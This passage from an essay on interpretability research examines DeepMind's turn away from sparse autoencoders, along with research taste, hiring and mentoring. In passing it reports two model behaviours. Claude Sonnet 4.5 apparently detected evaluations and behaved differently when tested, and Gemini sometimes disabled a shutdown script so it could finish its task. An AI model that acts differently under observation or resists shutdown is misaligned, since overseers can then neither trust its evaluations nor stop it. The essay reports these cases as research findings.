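Nothing in the team's account suggests that a researcher proposed such a test early on and Nanda refused, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to having one lead. But he set the direction of a team that spent half a year without a good measure of progress, and the team would probably have looked for one if he had asked in January. A lead's enthusiasm can prolong a mistake in this way even when nobody is afraid to object.

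His position probably also sped up the reversal. When the tests went badly, the team could change its priorities without persuading everyone who still believed in the old ones. Its members still disagree about how much research should follow curiosity, but they changed course anyway. A group that needed everyone's consent might have been slower to move away from sparse autoencoders, though it might also have committed fewer people to them.

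It was also easier for Nanda to admit the mistake because he hadn't invented the method, so its failure hurt his reputation less than it would have hurt an inventor's. It helped, too, that his managers were used to reporting disappointments. In their 2024 summary, they wrote that fewer people used Tracr than they had hoped, and that research on how models learn during training had mostly failed to improve safety. They had decided to stop investing in that research. A small lab that has promised its only funder results from one method would find it harder to be this candid.

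Nanda drew a lesson about his own taste. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become much less confident in his ability to predict which sophisticated techniques would matter. The team's new rules rely less on that ability:

- Try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model or reading its written reasoning.
- When following curiosity, stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
- Aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is working.
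- At the end of that time, talk to somebody outside the project, and extend it only once if there is still no proxy task.

The time limit catches dead ends early, but it also cuts off good ideas that are slow to show results. Suppose a good idea has a 60% chance of showing promise in any two-week period. A team that allows one extension will drop 16% of such ideas. If a good idea needs more preparation and has only a 10% chance in each period, the same rule will drop it 81% of the time. The team accepts that some kinds of research need longer periods, so somebody still has to judge which projects those are.

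### Other explanations for the turn

Shah and Farquhar attribute the move away from sparse autoencoders to the negative results. This fits the order of events, but failed tests of one method don't explain why the team gave up on the wider goal of reverse-engineering models instead of looking for a better way to pursue it. Two other developments probably also mattered.

AI models had improved enough for researchers to study behaviour that earlier models hardly showed, and the team's main example depends on this. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. When the team subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the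 rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The example supports simple methods more strongly than it supports the team's new way of working. Lindsey, whose team is one of the most successful in the field, prefers to explore interesting questions freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this difference, and think his team has good reasons to relax their rules but that most researchers don't.

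The parent group changed direction too. It used to avoid work on Google's current models because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. By 2026 it put much more emphasis on getting its methods into Google's products. Probes that need little compute suit a company that has to check huge numbers of prompts, while a complete account of a model's inner workings may never be finished. The team's new taste therefore also matched what its employer could use. Nanda's remarks about the team's freedom are evidence against managers having ordered the change, but he and Shah both work for the company, and nobody independent has studied the decision.

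A shortage of money explains little of what happened. The parent group was growing quickly in 2024, and few interpretability teams could have afforded to build Gemma Scope. If anything, a team with less money would have had to ask sooner whether the method was worth its cost.

### Criticism of the new direction and the team's replies

Some readers thought Nanda's new approach was also a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who ask how each project will have an impact are less likely to make important discoveries. The commenter said Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories before working them out. The commenter also complained that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and stopped trying to understand intelligence, but clarified in an edit that this was mainly about other parts of the field.

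Another reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so helped create the danger. These replies don't settle whether the field needs a breakthrough, but if it does, a team that drops most projects after a few weeks is unlikely to produce one.

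The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that some of the field should pursue it. But because many researchers already prefer elegant questions, the team expects that the next researcher to choose a project would do more good by working on practical problems. That depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, so the advice could become wrong if enough researchers follow it.

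Colleagues had already raised a related objection with Nanda, that ambitious research had produced sparse autoencoders, which he agrees are useful. He called this reasonable but disagreed. He was more critical of the argument that a method might overtake simple probes in a year or two if researchers kept working on it. He thinks a technique that will be useful in two years is probably already useful for something, and that a promise of later success is very hard to disprove. A lead who accepts this argument for her favourite project can repeat it every year, though some methods do take a long time to work.

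Yogesh makes a different criticism in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement, and that the pragmatic approach confuses the two. The team answers that a task can itself test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves a certain way, they can predict what it will do when they change something, then check whether they were right.

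The team investigated why Gemini appeared to resist being shut down. While solving maths problems, the model learned that it would soon be switched off, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of the team, read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems, according to Wiblin's summary of the first part of the interview. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, it always complied. They explained the behaviour in this setting without any special interpretability technique, although a different model might resist for other reasons.

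Yogesh's worry is still partly justified, because the team's mistake in 2024 was also to improve a measurement that didn't track its real goal. The new tasks are closer to that goal, but they can fail in the same way. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements of an intention to lie. It would score well on an easy test but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

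Shah and Farquhar believe that the team's change of course has significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. Nanda has unusual reach for the lead of such a small team. By mid-2025 he had mentored about fifty people, and he was taking on roughly eight more through MATS every six months. When he is right, many researchers can drop a poor method sooner. But if most of them also adopt his new rules, few will pursue the slow ideas that those rules tend to reject.

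## Interviews and mentoring records on passing taste to new hires

A team can adopt its lead's rules in an afternoon, but following them doesn't give anyone the judgement behind them. A team that wants to outlast its lead or catch her mistakes needs at least one other person with that judgement. Two rounds of interviews by MATS show whether organisations try to hire such people. Records of scientists and their students give some idea of how people learn judgement from a mentor.

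### Whom small labs wanted in 2024

For *Talent Needs*, yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, among others, and promised them all anonymity. They wrote up what they took to be the consensus, without saying how many people held each view.

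Organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff mainly wanted Iterators. They had very little demand for more Connectors, because the founder had usually started the lab to pursue their own ideas and needed help with those. One person, asked whether their organisation could use someone else with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good, and that many people who offer ideas don't have good ones. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, who could manage people and projects.

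Some of these growing organisations wanted an Amplifier who also had strong taste and vision, but several interviewees said such candidates tended to be worse at compromise. Because the job required cooperation and the existing leaders could supply the taste, the organisations preferred people who worked well with others to people with strong opinions who might not go along with those leaders.

This pattern may partly reflect how candidates reach an interview. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, 20 have good taste, 20 compromise well, and the two qualities are unrelated, so that 4 people have both. An organisation that interviews everyone with at least one of these qualities will meet 36 people. Only 4 of the 20 interviewees with good taste will compromise well, compared with all 16 interviewees without it. The interviewer may conclude that taste makes people difficult, even though the two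 qualities are unrelated among all applicants.

One reader of *Talent Needs* commented that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews are good evidence of who team leads want to hire while in charge, but much weaker evidence of what a team would need if its lead left.

### Teams with nobody to take over or object

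A lead who hires only for execution may still get a successor by luck. Suppose one in ten strong Iterators could also choose a team's projects well. If she hires four of them, the chance that at least one could replace her is 34%. If one of the four hires is instead someone who has already chosen projects elsewhere and has an even chance of doing it well for her team, the chance rises to 64%.

Working on the team for years may not improve those odds much, because researchers who never choose a problem don't find out whether they can choose well. Even a researcher who chose one project a year would have only five results after five years, which is very little evidence, and researchers who never chose would have none.

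A team doesn't notice that it has no successor until the lead leaves, but the lack of a critic can harm the team every year. A critic has to recognise a weak idea and be willing to say so, and an organisation that avoids candidates who might not go along with its leadership will miss some people who are willing. Being a critic takes less ability than being a successor, however. An Iterator who could never come up with a research agenda may still notice that the lead's latest project measures the wrong thing.

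According to yams and colleagues, experienced Iterators often do well in jobs meant for Connectors, although some Iterators never lead a team. Their interviewees said that study and experiments alone don't fully develop a Connector's skills, and that Connectors also need people to argue with regularly. Connectors can take a long time to produce anything useful, so a lab with one year of funding has a good reason not to hire an inexperienced one.

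### A shortage of supervisors in late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews. John Teichman interviewed all the hiring managers, research leads and funders himself, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Because each lead's time is limited, they looked for people who needed hardly any supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted.

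Hiring on trusted recommendations saves the lead's time but could make her blind spots harder to correct. The colleagues she trusts may share her views, and the people they recommend may have learned from the same few mentors.

According to MATS, taste is perhaps the most essential skill that candidates lack and the hardest to develop. It is also hard to recognise. Organisations said three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or only executes well under close supervision. A successful thirteen-week project is therefore weak evidence that a fellow could run a team.

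Organisations still mostly wanted Iterators in 2025, but a majority of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experimental work. Nobody knows how accurate these employers' forecasts are. The interviewees in 2024 had made conflicting predictions, and when a reader asked how well the first study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

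If employers are right, automation could remove some of the jobs in which people acquire taste. New researchers often learn by running experiments for somebody more experienced, and an organisation has less reason to pay them for this if an agent can do it. Agents would also let beginners test many more ideas of their own, but how much they learn will depend on whether they can tell a good result from a bad one. Hiring managers told MATS that junior engineers often accept poorly designed code from AI tools, while senior engineers notice and correct the problems. Beginners who use agents may therefore need a supervisor even more than beginners did before.

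There is no shortage of people who want to learn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and field-builders have published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. It found no systematic data on the supply of leaders and founders. The closest figure it gives is from MATS, which reports that 10% of its pre-2025 participants have founded AI safety organisations. These founders may be among the people best able to take over an existing team, but someone who can raise money for their own agenda has less reason to take on someone else's.

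### Practising on a mentor's judgement

Most advice on learning research taste tries to make up for how slowly researchers get feedback on their choice of problems. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) suggests ways to get far more feedback, though of lower quality. Nanda gives similar advice, and neither has tested it in an experiment. Olah calls his post a rough note and says only that he thinks such exercises improved his own taste and have helped the occasional person he mentored.

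In Chris Olah's first exercise, a researcher lists some ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ratings they still disagree about after some thought. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah described this as probably the most useful exercise. Nanda recommends that learners predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking which of two experiments to run, then look into any surprises. A mentor can comment on ten ideas in about an hour, whereas one team would need two and a half years to carry them out as thirteen-week projects.

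The learner gets better at predicting the mentor, which is useful only to the extent that the mentor is right. The low agreement in TASTE and the misleading early scores in Si and colleagues' study are reasons for caution, though a lead may well judge better than those raters did. A learner probably gains more from discussing why the mentor gave an idea a 3 than from the score alone, because the mentor may mention an obstacle or an earlier paper that the learner can check.

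A team could measure whether a learner is catching up with the mentor by having the learner predict the mentor's choices. If the learner's accuracy rose from 55% in an early period to 75% in a later one, the team would need about 90 predictions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At five predictions a week, collecting both sets would take 36 weeks, almost three times as long as a typical fellowship.

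### Learning from results and reasons

Reviewing past decisions can show whether the mentor was right as well as what the mentor thought. Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect before a project and to ask afterwards how much of the outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. Olah suggests paying attention when other people try an idea the researcher also had, because this gives results for projects the researcher never started, which are otherwise the hardest to learn from. But people mostly publish ideas that worked, so a researcher who learns from papers will see too few failures.

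Some evidence suggests that past results contain lessons that people miss. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on earlier results, and it made better predictions than their experts, but it learned from many comparisons with known answers. A researcher who reviews four projects a year may draw confident lessons from results that were mostly luck.

In *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, Africa (2026) looks back at two projects in which junior researchers set aside advice from Geoffrey Irving, a more senior alignment researcher. The first studied whether models can tell when they are being tested. Irving suggested a method that needed few resources and was based on replaying data from real use, but Africa and a colleague first spent a few months comparing pairs of transcripts before finding that replay worked very well. In the second project, Irving advised exploring the possible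 designs of a training document systematically. The junior researchers instead went ahead with one kind of design and got fairly good results that were hard to explain.

The first case is better evidence of Irving's taste, because the researchers eventually tried his method. In the second, nobody knows whether a systematic search would have been worth the time. Africa also chose both examples to illustrate how good Irving's advice is, so they can't show how often a junior researcher was right to ignore it. A record of every piece of advice, written before the results came in, would be more informative.

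Beginners can also start with decisions that give fast feedback. Nanda tells them to master coding, running experiments and analysing data first, and to rely on other people to choose the problem. Olah warns against looking for the perfect problem before getting any practical experience, and suggests helping with somebody else's project in the area. This work teaches researchers what experiments can show and how long they take, which they need to know to choose problems themselves.

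It is less clear how far these skills carry over to choosing problems. Nanda thinks that improving one part of taste often improves the others, and yams and colleagues consider Perez an example of somebody who developed taste largely through experiments. But they name only people who succeeded, and there is no count of researchers who ran hundreds of experiments and still chose projects poorly. Quick feedback can also make people better at the wrong thing, as when Nanda's own team spent half a year improving its sparse autoencoders.

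Finally, a learner can ask for reasons. Nanda recommends repeating the mentor's argument in one's own words and asking what is missing. Olah suggests interviewing several researchers about how they pick problems, which would also reveal where a lead's views are unusual. The discussions in TASTE partly tested what people learn from each other's reasons. They corrected misunderstandings without raising overall agreement, so people may learn facts this way more easily than they learn which considerations matter most.

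The mentor also has to know what needs explaining. Irving has repeatedly told Africa that his suggestions aren't special and that he just says what seems obvious to him. Africa guesses that other people miss the obvious because they hold mistaken assumptions. If so, a mentor may explain an idea well but leave out the step the learner needs, not realizing that anyone would assume otherwise.

### Knowledge that people pass on in person

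The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words. For instance, most of us can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it in a crowd. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

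For a research team, this is a reason to have new hires work beside the lead instead of reading her notes. Olah told 80,000 Hours that two people who program together pass on a lot that is hard to communicate any other way. But he was talking about technique, which he distinguishes from taste. The laboratories Collins studied were also learning how to build something that somebody else had already decided was worth building. And a laboratory soon knows if it has missed something, because its laser doesn't work, while a researcher who has picked up only half of a lead's taste may not find out for years.

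Wei's personal account is more about choosing problems. He found that working closely with a very successful researcher forced him to develop his taste, because such people have no interest in incremental ideas. They are also busy, and he found them more willing to give their time to someone who works with their students or the people they manage. A lead with little time could similarly train one or two researchers closely and have them train the rest, though some of her tacit knowledge could be lost at each step.

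### Should students follow their mentor's topics?

Academic records cover many more mentors and students than any training programme, but good students tend to choose good mentors, so it is hard to tell how much of a student's success is due to the mentor. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the mentor's effect from the student's ability using records of 37,157 scientists. They put mentors into groups of six with similar records on 11 measures, such as citations, field and number of students. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The researchers compared the prizewinners' students from before the prize with the other mentors' students.

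The future prizewinners' students were about five times as likely as the other students to win prizes themselves. After adjusting for other differences, including the students' own citations, they were about twice as likely. That adjustment may go too far, because good training should increase a student's citations. Both groups found their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they started out about equally promising.

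For roughly ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students received fewer citations than the others, 28 a year against 37, but they later pulled ahead. Ma and colleagues think the mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and present findings, but did not measure this directly. A famous mentor's contacts could also help a student win prizes. If the tacit knowledge explanation is right, the benefit of learning from somebody with good taste can take a decade to appear, much longer than most AI safety teams have existed.

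Students were more successful if they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. The paper gives two different figures for the second effect. For a student who writes 30% of their papers with the mentor instead of 10%, the odds of winning a prize are about 26% lower according to the text and about 43% lower according to the results table.

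Successful students tend to leave their mentor's topics, but this doesn't show that leaving makes them successful. Selection could explain much of the pattern. The matching made the mentors comparable, but the students chose whether to leave. A confident student with good ideas is more likely to leave and might have done just as well by staying. Joint papers, whatever their quality, may also hurt a student's chances because other scientists assume that the mentor had the ideas.

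Two other studies reached different conclusions. In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analysed about half a million mentoring records. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 new biomedical faculty members in the US.

| Study | Measure of success | Students did best with |
|---|---|---|
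| Ma and colleagues | Prizes, election to the US National Academy of Sciences and citations | Topics unlike the mentor's |
| Xing and colleagues | Long-term citations | Topics moderately different from the mentor's |
| Ding and colleagues | Grants, papers and citations in the first ten years as an independent researcher | Topics close to the mentor's |

The timing of the measures may explain some of the disagreement. Staying close to a mentor's topic lets a new researcher use familiar methods and produce results quickly, which helps with early grants. Prizes usually come later and reward work that looks original. Ding and colleagues attribute the early advantage mainly to better transfer of tacit knowledge rather than to the adviser's reputation, because comparisons by field and by the adviser's status fitted that explanation better. They also found no sign that staying close made the early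 papers less disruptive.

Their result also has a selection problem, because everyone in the study already had a faculty job. If universities prefer candidates with their own research identity, those who got a job while staying close to their adviser's topic may have been unusually good. They would then have won more grants on any topic.

Xing and colleagues identified each pair's topics by linking papers that other papers cite together and looking for clusters. Most of the top fifth of students had worked on some of their mentor's topics and some new ones. These students were slightly less likely than others to have worked only on new topics. However, productive students have more topics, which alone makes a mixture more likely. If each topic has a 40% chance of being new, a student with two topics has a mixture 48% of the time, and a student with four has one 84% of the time. The mixture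 could therefore be a sign of productivity as much as a cause of success.

A second mentor may also help. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success than the graduate mentor, and researchers who combined the two mentors' different expertise tended to be more successful. A small team could hire people who have worked under another lead, or lend its researchers to another team for a few months.

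All these studies measure what is good for the student, which can differ from what is good for the team. At a university, students usually have their own laboratories by the time they leave their mentor's topic. In a team that works on one person's agenda, a researcher who wants to study something else may have to resign. If they do, the lead has trained an excellent independent researcher but still has no successor.

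### Copying a lead and disagreeing with her

If a lead who is right about 75% of projects trained a new hire to copy her judgement exactly, he would also be right 75% of the time and could replace her the day she left. Until then, he could not catch her mistakes, because he would make the same ones. A second researcher who was equally accurate but made independent mistakes would agree with her only 62.5% of the time.

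If the lead judges two new hires by how often they agree with her, she will prefer the one who copies her taste. Mentors may tend to do this. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of 62 highly productive mentors, in which the students they named as their most successful overwhelmingly had careers essentially the same as their own. The lead can't simply reward disagreement either, because someone guessing at random would disagree with her half the time. She needs results to tell independent judgement from poor judgement.

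Established researchers give students contradictory advice about whether to listen to their mentors. In the suggestions Olah collected, Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Another contributor tells students not to listen to their advisers at all, and jokes that this advice can be used against itself. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns of survivorship bias, because we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start.

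He also describes students who adjust their interests to what their adviser will accept. They choose ideas that are compromises instead of good ideas, and miss the chance to develop taste. He advises them to move to a group that shares their interests, or to adopt their current group's interests for a while and practise choosing well within them. Most of the successful students in the study by Xing and colleagues did something similar to the second option, working on their mentor's topics as well as new ones.

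A new hire could spend the first year predicting the lead's decisions and the second making some of their own. The most informative projects would be those the new hire wants to do and the lead would have rejected, if both write down their reasons beforehand. A project they both like can't show whose judgement is better. If one researcher in a team of four spends thirteen weeks on a project the lead would have rejected and it fails, the team loses about 6% of its research time for the year.
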